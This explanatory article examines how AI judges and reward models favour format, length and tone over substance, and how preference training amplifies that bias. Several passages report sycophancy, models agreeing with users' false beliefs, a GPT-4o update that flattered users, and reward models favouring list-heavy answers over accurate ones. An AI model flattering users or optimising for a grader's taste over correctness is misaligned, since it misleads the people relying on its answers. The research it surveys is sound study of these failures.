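Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, lowers the average a lot. Without it, the other three judges succeed about 70% of the time across all conditions. Surprisingly, the smallest judge did best, ahead of a much larger model from the same family.

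Part of the explanation may be that the smaller Qwen model varied its scores more. Restyling an idea changed its scores more than the larger model's, but the smaller model was also better at detecting changes in substance. OpenReviewer, a judge trained to review papers, hardly reacted to style in one condition, but it also never scored a stronger idea above a weaker one in that condition. A judge that gives everything nearly the same score will pass any test of format bias, so such tests mean little unless the judge can also recognise depth.

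Some sensitivity to style is reasonable too. Clarity scores changed most, and a wordy description may really be less clear. But restyling also affected which ideas would get funding or laboratory time. When Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas, changing the style altered 4.6% of the top five and 15.9% of the top thirty.

### Do the judges' choices track knowledge?

A judge's preferences for format and tone would do little harm if they only broke ties between equally good answers. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) examines whether models that score well with a judge are also more knowledgeable and accurate. It uses Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions on which a GPT-4 judge compares each model's answers with those of an older GPT-4.

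They asked the judge for an overall verdict and for separate verdicts on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness. Across the models they tested, and averaged over four different judges, the overall score had these correlations with the separate ones:

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
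| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The striking figure for style is easy to overinterpret. Correctness also had a high correlation, so the judges weren't ignoring it. The same judge also gave all the verdicts, so its mark for style may have repeated its general impression of the answer, much as Hosking's crowdworkers let one quality influence their ratings of another.

Feuer and colleagues tested cause and effect more directly by altering the answers of the highest-scoring model. Changing one important fact in each answer, for example from "always" to "never", lowered the model's score by 13%, and making the wording repetitive lowered it by 8%. Rewriting the answers in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone lowered the score by 96%, and compressing them as far as possible lowered it by 63%.

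A judge needs some knowledge of the subject to notice a false statement, but not to notice sarcasm. One error may also leave most of a long answer intact. The penalty for short answers is more worrying for depth. The researchers told the model that shortened the answers to keep every factual claim, but it may still have dropped explanations and connections. If judges penalise short answers in general, even the engineer's two-sentence advice about moving the scheduled reports would score badly.

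Feuer and colleagues also compared how different benchmarks ranked eight leading models. The judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the human votes on Chatbot Arena, but only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two benchmarks that check answers against known solutions. The human votes correlated more strongly with these two, at 0.65 and 0.68. One would expect this pattern if the judge matched people's taste in presentation better than their ability to recognise a correct answer, but eight models are too few to be confident of that.

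The researchers' own benchmark, SOS-Bench, combines 19 existing tests of knowledge, instruction following and safety, with about 152,000 questions. They used it on three versions of Llama 3 8B, before and after preference training with DPO:

| Training data before DPO | Judge's score | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 |

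The judge's scores rose for all three models and more than doubled for two, while each model lost one or two points on world knowledge. The judge had some basis for the higher scores, because safety improved in all three models and instruction following improved in two. But these gains were mostly small and can't easily explain why the judge's scores rose so much.

The source of the preference pairs offers a simpler explanation. All three models learned from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 had rated the answers, and a GPT-4 judge then graded the results.

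## How does training turn a slight preference into a habit?

If a reward model scores lists even slightly higher than prose, the language model it trains can end up producing a list almost every time when β, the penalty for moving away from the original model, is low. This happens because training makes high-scoring answers more likely instead of matching the proportions in the raters' preferences.

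### From a small bonus to a large change

The mathematics starts from the two-part objective of preference training, which is the expected score minus β times the distance from the starting model. For a single prompt, it is a sum over all possible answers $y$:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

The probabilities $\pi(y)$ must add up to one, so making one answer more likely makes others less likely. At the optimum no such exchange can raise the total, which means that a little extra probability must be worth the same wherever it goes. Differentiating with respect to $\pi(y)$ gives that worth, which equals some constant $c$ for every answer:

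$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) = c$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives the rule from the first section, in which the ideal model multiplies each starting probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and then rescales. (*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains the same proof.)

Now suppose that an answer's score is a mark for its content plus a bonus b if it is a list. Suppose also that the starting model's lists and prose answers have the same range of content marks. Dividing the probability of a list by the probability of prose then cancels everything to do with content:

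$$\frac{P(\text{list})}{P(\text{prose})} = \frac{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{list})}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{prose})} \times e^{b/\beta}$$

Training multiplies the odds of a list by $e^{b/\beta}$. In the preference pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, structured answers beat unstructured ones 65.5% of the time, which corresponds to a bonus of $b = 0.64$. The table shows the effect of that bonus on a model that starts with lists in half of its answers and on one that starts with lists in a tenth.

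| β | Odds multiplied by | Lists, starting from 50% | Lists, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 65.5% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 78% | 29% |
| 0.2 | 25 | 96% | 73% |
| 0.1 | about 600 | 99.8% | 99% |

With β at 0.1, a value researchers often use, both models end up writing almost every answer as a list, even though raters chose the unstructured answer about a third of the time.

The top row contains the one case where the model reproduces the raters' proportions. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that this happens when β is 1 and the starting model has no preference of its own. They also consider training with no penalty, where the best policy is to give one answer every time if 51% of raters prefer it and 49% prefer another.

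Raising β to 1 would prevent this, but β applies to every feature of an answer. A model that hardly learns to prefer lists would also hardly learn to prefer correct or relevant answers with a similar lead in score. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that common settings, including a weak penalty, tend to define an optimum that concentrates on one kind of answer. If they are right, better training algorithms won't restore variety, because they would only reach that narrow optimum more reliably.

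### Where the formula exaggerates

The 600-fold figure describes a perfectly trained model, but real training stops earlier. Xiao and colleagues note that stopping early weakens the effect, although training still moves the model toward the same optimum. The figure also depends on every list getting the same bonus, and a reward model might well favour lists for packing advice and prose for a letter of condolence.

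Another assumption is that the starting model could have written either format for any given question. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general result about how training changes the share of answers with some feature. They study agreement with a user's false belief, but the proof also applies to lists. If the starting model uses the feature with probability p on a given question, the change is proportional to p(1 − p). This is largest when the model uses the feature half the time, and close to zero when it nearly always or nearly never does. A model that lists in half of its answers might have an even chance of listing on every question, or it might always list on half of the questions and never on the rest. In the second case, training would not change how often it lists.

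The same proof shows that strong training can reverse the direction of the change. Suppose every list scores 0.64 and prose answers score 0, except for one in a hundred that gives an excellent diagnosis and scores 2. If half of the starting answers are lists, the ideal model writes lists 64% of the time with β at 1. With β at 0.1, it almost always gives the excellent diagnosis, because a low β favours the very highest scores over a good average. Strong optimisation would therefore help the engineer's advice about the slow web service if the reward model scored it much higher than the generic list. That is doubtful, given the earlier finding that reward models score vague answers above specific ones about 61% of the time.

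Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the scores predict the direction of change. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When they then generated several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others.

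### Picking the best of four

Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of several answers, shows how selection amplifies a slight preference. Suppose a model writes a list half the time, a developer generates four answers to each question, and the reward model scores lists slightly higher. If the answers are otherwise equally good, even a tiny difference puts every list above every prose answer. A prose answer is selected only when all four are prose, which happens 0.5⁴ ≈ 6% of the time, so the share of lists rises from 50% to 94%.

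In practice, lists increase much less than they would if format alone decided which answer was chosen. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues tried best-of-n with Meta's 2024 chat model Llama-3-8B-it and a reward model deliberately biased towards lists and bold text. As n grew, the share of answers with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%, and the share with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9%. If the reward model had scored only format, and every candidate answer had had the same 57.1% chance of containing a list, four candidates per question would have been enough to raise the share with lists to 97%. The gap suggests that content still influenced the scores, and that on many questions all the candidates had the same format.

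### How little biased data it takes

Zhang and colleagues made that biased reward model in an experiment on how reward models acquire preferences. They began with 71,600 preference pairs from UltraFeedback and removed every pair in which an answer contained the format they were studying. A reward model trained on the rest had no preference for lists, choosing the list in 51% of test pairs in which the answers differed only in format.

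The researchers then added a few pairs, each containing an answer with a list and the same answer without it, and always labelled the version with the list as better.

| Biased pairs added | Chose the list | Chose the bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% | – |

If the percentages refer to the original 71,600 pairs, the smallest dose was about 100 pairs, yet it produced most of the effect on lists. Doubling the dose from 0.70% to 1.40% added only two points.

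The experiment made the bias unusually easy to learn. The added pairs differed only in format, so nothing else could explain their labels, and no other pair in the data contradicted the pattern. In ordinary data, lists appear among both the chosen and the rejected answers, and the content differs too, so a hundred careless choices by raters probably wouldn't have the same effect. Still, the result shows that a reward model can learn to prefer a format from a tiny part of its data if the rest contains no evidence for or against that format.

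Removing bold text from the training data didn't fully prevent a preference for it either. The reward model still chose bold text 57.5% of the time.

### What happened to the models' own answers

Zhang and colleagues then used the reward models to train Llama-3-8B-it, which already used plenty of lists. The model generated five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts, and a reward model picked the best and worst of each five. The researchers trained the language model on these pairs using DPO, with β at 0.1. They did this with four reward models, and lists and bold text became more common each time.

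One of the four was the reward model that had shown no preference for lists. Perhaps the answers with lists also tended to be fuller or better in other ways, so selecting for those qualities also selected for lists. If so, removing a reward model's format bias won't necessarily stop the language model from writing more lists.

A second experiment started with a model that had only been fine-tuned on example answers and used far less formatting. The researchers used the reward model biased towards both formats and compared three training methods. Offline DPO trains once on answers that the starting model wrote. Iterative DPO repeats this in rounds, each using fresh answers from the latest version of the model. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, also scores fresh answers throughout training.

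| Model | Answers with lists | Answers with bold text | Wins against GPT-4, adjusted for length | School maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 27.0% | 0.4% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 44.8% | 4.2% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 55.6% | 26.9% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 46.9% | 22.7% | 28.8% | 73.6% |

The odds of a list rose by a factor of between 2.2 and 3.4. This is far below 600, although the comparison is inexact because the researchers didn't measure the size of this reward model's bonus. Under iterative DPO, bold text went from appearing in about one answer in 270 to more than one in four, which multiplies the odds by about 100. The reward model favoured bold text about as consistently as lists (in 83% and 80% of test pairs), so something else must explain the difference. Lists may suit only some questions, while almost any answer has a few words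 to put in bold.

The methods that use fresh answers amplified both formats more than offline DPO did, probably because offline DPO can only choose among answers from a model that hardly ever used bold text. With fresh answers, once the model starts using bold, the next round contains many more bold answers for the reward model to pick. Zhang and colleagues add that changing the format is easier for a model than improving the content, so training for higher scores tends to change the format first.

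The last two columns are the most relevant to depth. After iterative DPO, a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's answers about three times as often as before, even after adjusting for length. The model's maths score rose by less than four points, and its score on a programming test fell from 63.4% to 62.8%. Neither test measures the quality of advice, so the answers may have improved in ways the tests missed. But GPT-4 was again grading a model that had learned from GPT-4's ratings, and the length adjustment does not correct for a preference for bold text.

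These experiments used 2024 models with 8 billion parameters. The researchers say they didn't have the resources to repeat the experiments on larger models, and the leading developers rarely publish enough about their training for outsiders to check whether the results apply to their models.

### Longer answers and Arena votes

Researchers have documented this kind of growth most thoroughly for length. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues studied preference training in three settings and found that most of the increase in reward came from longer answers. When they replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded length alone, training still produced most of the improvement that ordinary preference training had made over the fine-tuned model. A model judged this improvement, so the result reflects the judge's preferences as much as the effect of training. They traced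 the problem mainly to the reward models, which had learned a preference for length from the data.

Developers can also tune models to win votes. A high rank on Chatbot Arena is good publicity, and voters reward length and a positive tone as well as substance. When Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a second-place Arena score for Llama 4 Maverick. That score came from an experimental version that Meta had tuned for human voters, which wrote long, cheerful answers with many emojis. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when Arena added it.

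That difference of 30 places shows how much a developer can gain by tuning for voters. It is unclear how much of the gain came from format, because the two versions may have differed in other ways too.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on Arena before the launch, though Arena disputed parts of the paper. Testing many versions and publishing the best score is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models. Even if all 27 had been equally good, we would expect the top score to be about two standard errors too high. If they differed mainly in style, the winner would be the one whose style voters liked most.

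In the same month, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that training had put too much weight on short-term signs of what users liked.

### A separate route to familiar content

A generic answer can also become a habit because its content is familiar, even if the reward model gives no bonus for format. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call the preference for familiar text typicality bias. They cite psychological research suggesting that people like what they have met before and tend to find easily read statements more believable. Raters may therefore prefer a predictable answer to an equally good but less usual one.

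The probability that a base model gives to a text is a convenient measure of its typicality. Zhang, Yu and colleagues assume that the reward consists of an answer's true usefulness plus α times the logarithm of this probability:

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

Putting this reward into the formula for the ideal model gives

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\; e^{\left(r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\right)/\beta} \;=\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

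If several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, so training raises their starting probabilities to the power γ = 1 + α/β and rescales them. With α at 0.4 and β at 0.1, γ is 5. Two equally useful answers that start at 60% and 40% end up at 88% and 12%, because 0.6⁵ is about 7.6 times 0.4⁵.

Less common answers lose far more of their probability. Suppose the starting model gives missing caches as the cause of a slow web service nine times out of ten and scheduled reports one time in ten, and the two suggestions are equally good. With γ at 5, the odds against scheduled reports go from 9 to 1 to about 59,000 to 1. The model still contains the information that scheduled reports can slow down a database, but it will almost never mention them first.

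To test whether α is above zero, the researchers used 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The researchers used two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, to measure each answer's average predictability per token. They then fitted the Bradley–Terry formula to see how well a difference in predictability explained which answer people had found more helpful. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, with a standard error of 0.07.

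The estimate of 0.57 uses the average log-probability per token, but γ applies to the log-probability of the whole answer, so 0.57 has to be divided by the number of tokens in the answer. For an answer of 200 tokens, α is about 0.003. With β at 0.1, that gives a γ of about 1.03, which would hardly change a 60/40 split. Putting 0.57 straight into the formula would wrongly give a γ of 6.7.

Typicality can still matter a great deal when one answer is much more predictable than another. In the HelpSteer data, an answer one standard deviation more predictable than the other had 1.42 times the odds of getting the higher rating. This equals a bonus of 0.35, which multiplies an answer's odds by 33 when β is 0.1, according to the formula used earlier for lists. The measured bias is therefore large enough to favour conventional answers over unusual ones, but it doesn't imply that training turns every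 small difference in probability into a huge one.

It is also unclear how much of the measured bias is a preference for familiarity itself. The main comparison matched the answers on correctness but not on length or clarity. Predictable text is often clearer, and clear answers are more helpful. In four other preference datasets, the chosen answer was the more predictable one in 54 to 62% of pairs. Those pairs weren't matched on correctness, and GPT-4 labelled at least one of the datasets.

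### Two tests from 2026

If raters' taste for the familiar makes models predictable, most of the change should come when models learn from preference pairs. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through each stage of training. At every stage, the models wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. The researchers then used a base model from the other family to measure how surprising each story was per token.

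Training made the stories more predictable, by 7 to 9% for OLMo-2 and by 24 to 25% for Zephyr. But almost all of the change came from fine-tuning on example answers, before the models had seen any preference pairs. After DPO, the stories were very slightly less predictable to the outside model. This result counts against typicality bias as the main cause, at least for short stories by these two model families.

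The result is different when the stories are measured with a family's own trained model. Relative to the family's base model, the trained model predicted the DPO stories considerably better than the fine-tuned ones. Preference training seems to have moved the stories towards a style particular to the family without making them more predictable in general. Part of this result arises because models predict their own writing well. But OLMo-2's fine-tuned and DPO stories show the same shift, and neither of the two models used to measure them had written them.

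Nik Khah and Bahreini also asked each model to judge which of two stories was better. If training had taught the models to favour predictable writing, the trained versions should have chosen the more predictable story more often than their base models did. By the researchers' best estimates, this preference grew by less than one percentage point. With only ten prompts, they couldn't rule out an increase of about five points for the pairs that differed most. Training did make the models more sensitive to a story's length and to the order of the two stories.

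The amplification formula predicts a change in writing without a matching change in taste, because a small, constant bonus can change a model's output a lot even if the preference doesn't grow. The study supports this only indirectly, since its judges were the language models themselves and not the reward signal that had trained them.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) found in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that fine-tuning doesn't always narrow what a model writes. They divided the similarity among a model's answers to the same prompt by the similarity among people's answers, so a ratio above 1 means that the model's answers vary less than people's. On three large opinion surveys, three of the four small chat models they tested started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After enough fine-tuning on real people's responses, all four came close to 1. On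 programming problems, the models' ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64, and fine-tuning moved them towards 1 from both directions.

Fine-tuning makes a model's output roughly as varied as the examples it learns from. Zephyr's examples were conversations generated by ChatGPT, which may be why the model's stories became much more predictable during fine-tuning. Skobelev and colleagues didn't test preference training. They expect more data to correct the errors caused by too few examples, but not the narrowing caused by the preference objective itself.

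## Do models lack expert knowledge, or fail to use it?

A model that gives the booking company the four familiar suggestions may never have learned how queues behave. Or it may have learned this, but training made it unlikely to use the knowledge, as in the example of the scheduled reports. The list format may also have led the model to name remedies before it had identified the cause. Or the question may have left out too much, since the company didn't say how busy its database was or that it ran reports at peak hours.

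In principle, these explanations are easy to tell apart. If the model can correctly answer a question about what happens to response times when a server goes from 80% to 90% use, the knowledge isn't missing. If it then gives a better diagnosis when asked for an expert's view, it wasn't using knowledge it had. If the answer improves when the model writes in prose or has time to reason, the format was part of the problem. If adding a few facts about the company improves the answer, the question left out detail the model needed. But the available studies each test only one or two of these explanations, on different models and questions, so they can't show how much each contributes.

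### How specialised the facts can get

*DepthCharge* (Sheppert, 2026) tested five commercial models with increasingly specialised questions about medicine, constitutional law, ancient Rome and quantum computing. The paper identifies them only as Models A to E, so it is hard to know how they compare with the best models of late 2026.

The questions follow up on each model's own answers. If influenza viruses come up in an answer, a later question might be which mutations make them resistant to the drug Tamiflu. Each tier has three rounds of 30 questions, and the tiers run from common knowledge through textbook, professional and specialist knowledge to cutting-edge research. For each question, the software looks up a fact, and another language model then checks whether the answer contains it.

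| Tier | Where the facts come from | Correct answers, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Wikipedia summaries | 92–100% |
| Textbook | Full Wikipedia articles | 52–84% |
| Professional | Guidelines and professional standards | 17–77% |

The test ends when the product of the accuracies from all rounds so far falls below 20%. A model that scored 80%, 50% and 50% in three rounds would be down to 20%. No model got past round 11, so none faced the cutting-edge questions, which begin in round 13.

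A model's knowledge could be deep in one subject and shallow in another. Model D correctly answered 62% of the professional questions in quantum computing but only 20% of those in medicine. Model A did about as well on professional questions in medicine (77%) as on textbook ones (76%).

The decline may look steeper than it is. When the software couldn't find a fact to ask about, it counted the question as a failure, and Sheppert says this happened more often at specialist levels. A model could also lose credit for explaining the right idea without using the exact term. Even so, some of the gaps in knowledge are probably real, and they would explain a generic answer to a question about a rare mutation.

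Gaps in knowledge are a less convincing explanation for the slow web service, because the queueing formula appears in textbooks. Recalling a formula is also easier than seeing where it applies. Sheppert cites a study of automatic program repair in which models scored 81% when they could rely on memorised patterns and 43% when they had to apply those patterns with small variations.

### Knowing the concepts but not the connections

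An expert also knows how the facts relate to one another. Boudourides (2026), in *A Multi-Source Framework for Relational Validation of Large Language Models*, looked for this kind of knowledge in GPT-4, a 2023 model, by comparing it with ten specialist reference works on subjects ranging from Foucault and conspiracy theories to Roman recipes.

Encyclopedia editors add cross-references between related entries, and these form a rough map of the field. Boudourides gave GPT-4 the title of each entry and asked which other entries it would refer to if it were writing an encyclopedia. A link counted only if the answer contained another entry's exact title.

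GPT-4 did best on an encyclopedia of American hate groups. About 65% of its links there matched the editors', but it reproduced only 8% of the links the editors had made. For conspiracy theories, the figures were 43% and 5%. For Roman recipes and American social movements, GPT-4 reproduced none of the editors' links.

Boudourides concludes that GPT-4 recognises a field's concepts but not the relations between them, which would place it at the multistructural level of the SOLO scale. But the published results measure only the relations, so they don't test whether GPT-4 recognised the concepts.

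These results may also underestimate how many connections GPT-4 could make. If 65% of its links were correct and those made up 8% of the editors' links, then GPT-4 produced only about 12 links, right or wrong, for every 100 in the encyclopedia. The prompt printed in the paper doesn't include the list of entries, so GPT-4 had to guess the editors' exact titles, and a correct connection counted as missing if it was worded differently. That seems a more likely reason for the zero on American social movements than complete ignorance of how they relate. The prompt also asked for a list of names, so GPT-4 had no opportunity to explain any connection.

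### Avoidance, generic and expert answers

A model might have the relevant knowledge and still give a generic answer. *Inference time LLM alignment in single and multidomain preference spectrum*, a 2024 paper by Sadat Shahriar and colleagues, describes a way to change how expert a model's answers are without retraining it each time. The researchers had Claude 3 Sonnet write about 38,000 questions on medicine, law and finance, each from the point of view of an invented person, and then answer every question at three levels:

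- An avoidance answer declines to help and recommends a professional.
- A generic answer gives common knowledge, cautiously, and stresses the need to see a professional.
- An expert answer gives detailed advice for the person's situation.

Expert answers tended to be longer, so the researchers told Claude to vary the length at random.

Three people then sorted a sample of the answers into the three levels, with an agreement of 0.84, where 1 is perfect. They identified almost 99% of the avoidance answers correctly, but mistook 17% of the expert answers for generic ones and 17% of the generic answers for expert ones. The researchers attributed these mistakes to answers whose tone didn't match the level of their content. They suggest that the levels may be points on a continuous scale instead of separate categories.

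### A dial for expertise

The next step was to train Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a model with 7 billion parameters, to prefer expert answers to generic ones and generic answers to avoidance. The researchers used DPO for this. They then subtracted the model's original parameters from its new ones, which gave a long list of differences that they call an alignment vector. Adding a multiple of this vector to the original model makes its answers more or less expert:

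$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{original}} + \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{trained}} - \theta_{\text{original}})$$

Here θ stands for all the model's parameters. With λ at 0 the model is unchanged, with λ at 1 it is the trained model, and with λ below 0 it moves away from the training. The main test used Claude's three answers to each question and recorded which of them the model found most probable per token. These are the results for medicine:

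| λ | Expert most probable | Generic most probable | Avoidance most probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| 0 | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| −0.7 | 26% | 44% | 30% |
| −1.2 | 3% | 13% | 84% |

By this measure, the unchanged model was already 75% "expert" in medicine, 78% in law and 81% in finance. In a sample of answers the model actually wrote, GPT-4 classified 85 to 90% as expert.

The paper's examples make those percentages less impressive. In one, a 41-year-old accountant asks about worsening migraines with flashing lights and blind spots. The unchanged model replies with a numbered list, generic in the ordinary sense, that begins with regular exercise and over-the-counter painkillers. A reply like this can still count as expert because the study's "generic" answers were so cautious, so the three levels partly measure how willing a model is to give advice at all.

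The best evidence that the model has expert knowledge it doesn't use is that the vector worked across subjects. With λ at 0.5, the vector from medical training raised the share of expert answers from 81% to 100% in finance and from 78% to 100% in law. Medical answers can't have taught the model much law, so the vector must mainly have changed how it answered. The researchers could also make the model expert in one subject and evasive in another, but the effect was often weak because each vector affected all three subjects.

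A more expert manner doesn't guarantee good advice, and the researchers didn't test whether the answers were correct. The edited model's "expert" reply about the migraines recommends several examinations, including an MRI scan, and mentions "laser surgery or brain implants". Those details sound specialised but would be strange advice for someone who hasn't seen a doctor yet.

### An old idea about training

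Some people think later training changes only how a model presents knowledge it already has. In *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert traces this view to about 2023, when critics dismissed preference training as "just style transfer". Zhou and colleagues (2023) proposed a strong version, the superficial alignment hypothesis, in which a model learns its knowledge in pretraining and alignment only picks a format and tone.

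Some of Lambert's own examples fit this. He compared three open models' answers to 16 prompts before and after DPO. Before DPO, the answers tended to be a single block of prose. Afterwards, they gave the same facts but started with a definition, followed by headings and numbered lists.

But the strong version hasn't held up well. DPO also improved mathematics, programming and instruction following in Tülu 3, an open model from 2024. Lambert reports similar gains for other open models, but says the "just style" criticism still partly applies to such models. The gains show that training changed more than the format, but not whether it added new skills or made the models use existing ones more reliably.

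### Telling a model that it is an expert

If a model has expert knowledge that it isn't using, asking it to answer as an expert might help. In Shahriar's study, this instruction raised the share of questions on which the expert answer was most probable by only one to three percentage points.

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested such instructions on nine open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, using 27 tasks that covered factual knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. Some personas were simple, such as "You are an expert in biology". Others were written by a model to suit each question and were broad, focused or niche, such as an expert in history, in ancient history or in Minoan civilisation.

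Instructing a model to answer as an expert helped or made no significant difference in 78 to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of persona. The best case was Llama 3.1 70B, where focused expert personas improved performance on 37% of tasks and harmed it on none. In Gemma 2 27B, niche expert personas harmed performance on 22% of tasks, twice as many as they helped. On average, each step towards a narrower speciality raised accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points.

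Irrelevant details sometimes mattered more. Telling a model that its name was Gustavo or that its favourite colour was green could change its accuracy, lowering it by almost 30 points in the worst cases. The researchers reported the worst result from 12 names or six colours, so some of these drops may be due to chance, but a drop of almost 30 points is too large to dismiss as chance.

These results make it unlikely that models have a large store of factual knowledge that they use only when given the right job title. They are weaker evidence about advice, because every question had a checkable answer. A model needs to use what it has learned to pick the right option in a biology test, whatever its persona. The booking company's open question has more than one correct answer, including the generic list, so a persona can more easily change which one the model gives.

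### When a model only sounds more expert

Reviewing a scientific paper is closer to giving advice, since a reviewer must decide what matters most. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (Yang, Thelwall and He, 2026) compared human and model reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference. For 600 of the papers, the main model, Gemma 3 27B, wrote one review with standard instructions and another with an expert prompt, which told it to focus on matters such as the importance of the research and whether the evidence supported the claims.

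The researchers divided the reviews into separate criticisms and questions and had a model label each one. They checked whether the expert prompt made Gemma's reviews more like the human ones. They used the term "substantive convergence" when a feature became stronger and closer to its level in human reviews, and "formal amplification" when it became stronger but moved further from that level.

| Measure | Human reviewers | Gemma, standard prompt | Gemma, expert prompt |
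|---|---|---|---|
| Criticisms about contribution, assumptions or significance | 45% | 38% | 41% |
| Depth of argument (1 to 5) | 1.58 | 1.77 | 2.96 |
| SOLO score of questions | 2.80 | 3.17 | 3.59 |
| Questions that suggest a revision | 44% | 36% | 31% |

Only the first row shows Gemma getting closer to the human reviewers, with the expert prompt closing about two fifths of the gap in how often criticisms concerned the big issues. The prompt mainly changed the form of the arguments. On the depth scale, a bare claim scores 1, a claim with evidence scores 2 and a claim with a stated reason scores 3, so the typical criticism went from having little support to having an explicit reason. But fewer of the questions gave the paper's authors something to improve.

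Gemma could do the same with the slow web service. It might write that the company should add caching because repeated queries increase the load, and should measure the result in case the load has another cause. This advice includes a reason and a condition, like the engineer's, but it doesn't help the company decide whether caching is the right fix.

The size of the effect on argument depth is uncertain because Gemma also labelled the reviews in the main analysis, and its labels for whether a criticism included a reason agreed poorly with a human check (0.31, where 1 is perfect). Qwen3 32B's labels agreed much better (0.73). Differing from human reviewers isn't necessarily bad, since people often write reviews in a hurry and some authors would welcome more reasons. Yang and colleagues say that their measures describe what reviews do and don't rank their quality.

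### Does the format get in the way?

Language models write one token at a time and can't go back to change an earlier one. If a format requires the conclusion first, any reasoning that comes afterwards is too late to affect it. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, tested the effect of required formats, mainly JSON, which puts information into labelled fields so that other software can read it. This table shows the average accuracy of four models on school maths problems:

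| Model | Ordinary text | JSON with any fields | JSON with specified fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89% | 90% | 89% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87% | 87% | 23% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76% | 75% | 49% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 65% | 49% |

The largest drop, Claude 3 Haiku's fall from 87% to 23%, is probably the least informative. The paper also reports that the software could not read 60% of the model's JSON answers to these problems, which is about enough to explain the fall. Llama 3 8B's answers were unreadable 23% of the time. But the software could read nearly all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers, so that model's 27-point drop needs another explanation.

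A second task suggests why required formats can hurt performance. Models had to join the last letters of several words, and in OpenAI's JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so it answered before doing any reasoning. When models answered in ordinary text first and then converted the result, most performed almost as well as they did without a required format. Required formats could help when the task was to choose from a fixed set of options. For example, Gemini 1.5 Flash was better at picking one of 49 diagnoses in JSON mode.

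The paper drew a sharp reply in November 2024 from .txt, a company that sells software for producing structured output. Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, pointed out that the original prompts for JSON and ordinary text were different. One of the JSON prompts told the model to "use the tool" without saying what the tool was or even mentioning JSON. Kurt wrote clearer prompts, put the reasoning before the answer and repeated three of the tests on Llama 3 8B, with and without software that forced the model to keep to the format:

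| Task | Format not enforced | Format enforced |
|---|---|---|
| School maths | 77% | 78% |
| Last letters | 73% | 77% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 41% | 44% |

Kurt's company has an interest in the result, and the advantage of enforcing the format is small. On the last-letter task, it is about six answers out of 150. Both figures for that task come from a prompt that asked for JSON. With a prompt for ordinary text, the model scored about 66% without enforcement. In the original experiment, JSON mode scored below 10% on this task, so the rerun does show that a required format needn't cause a large loss.

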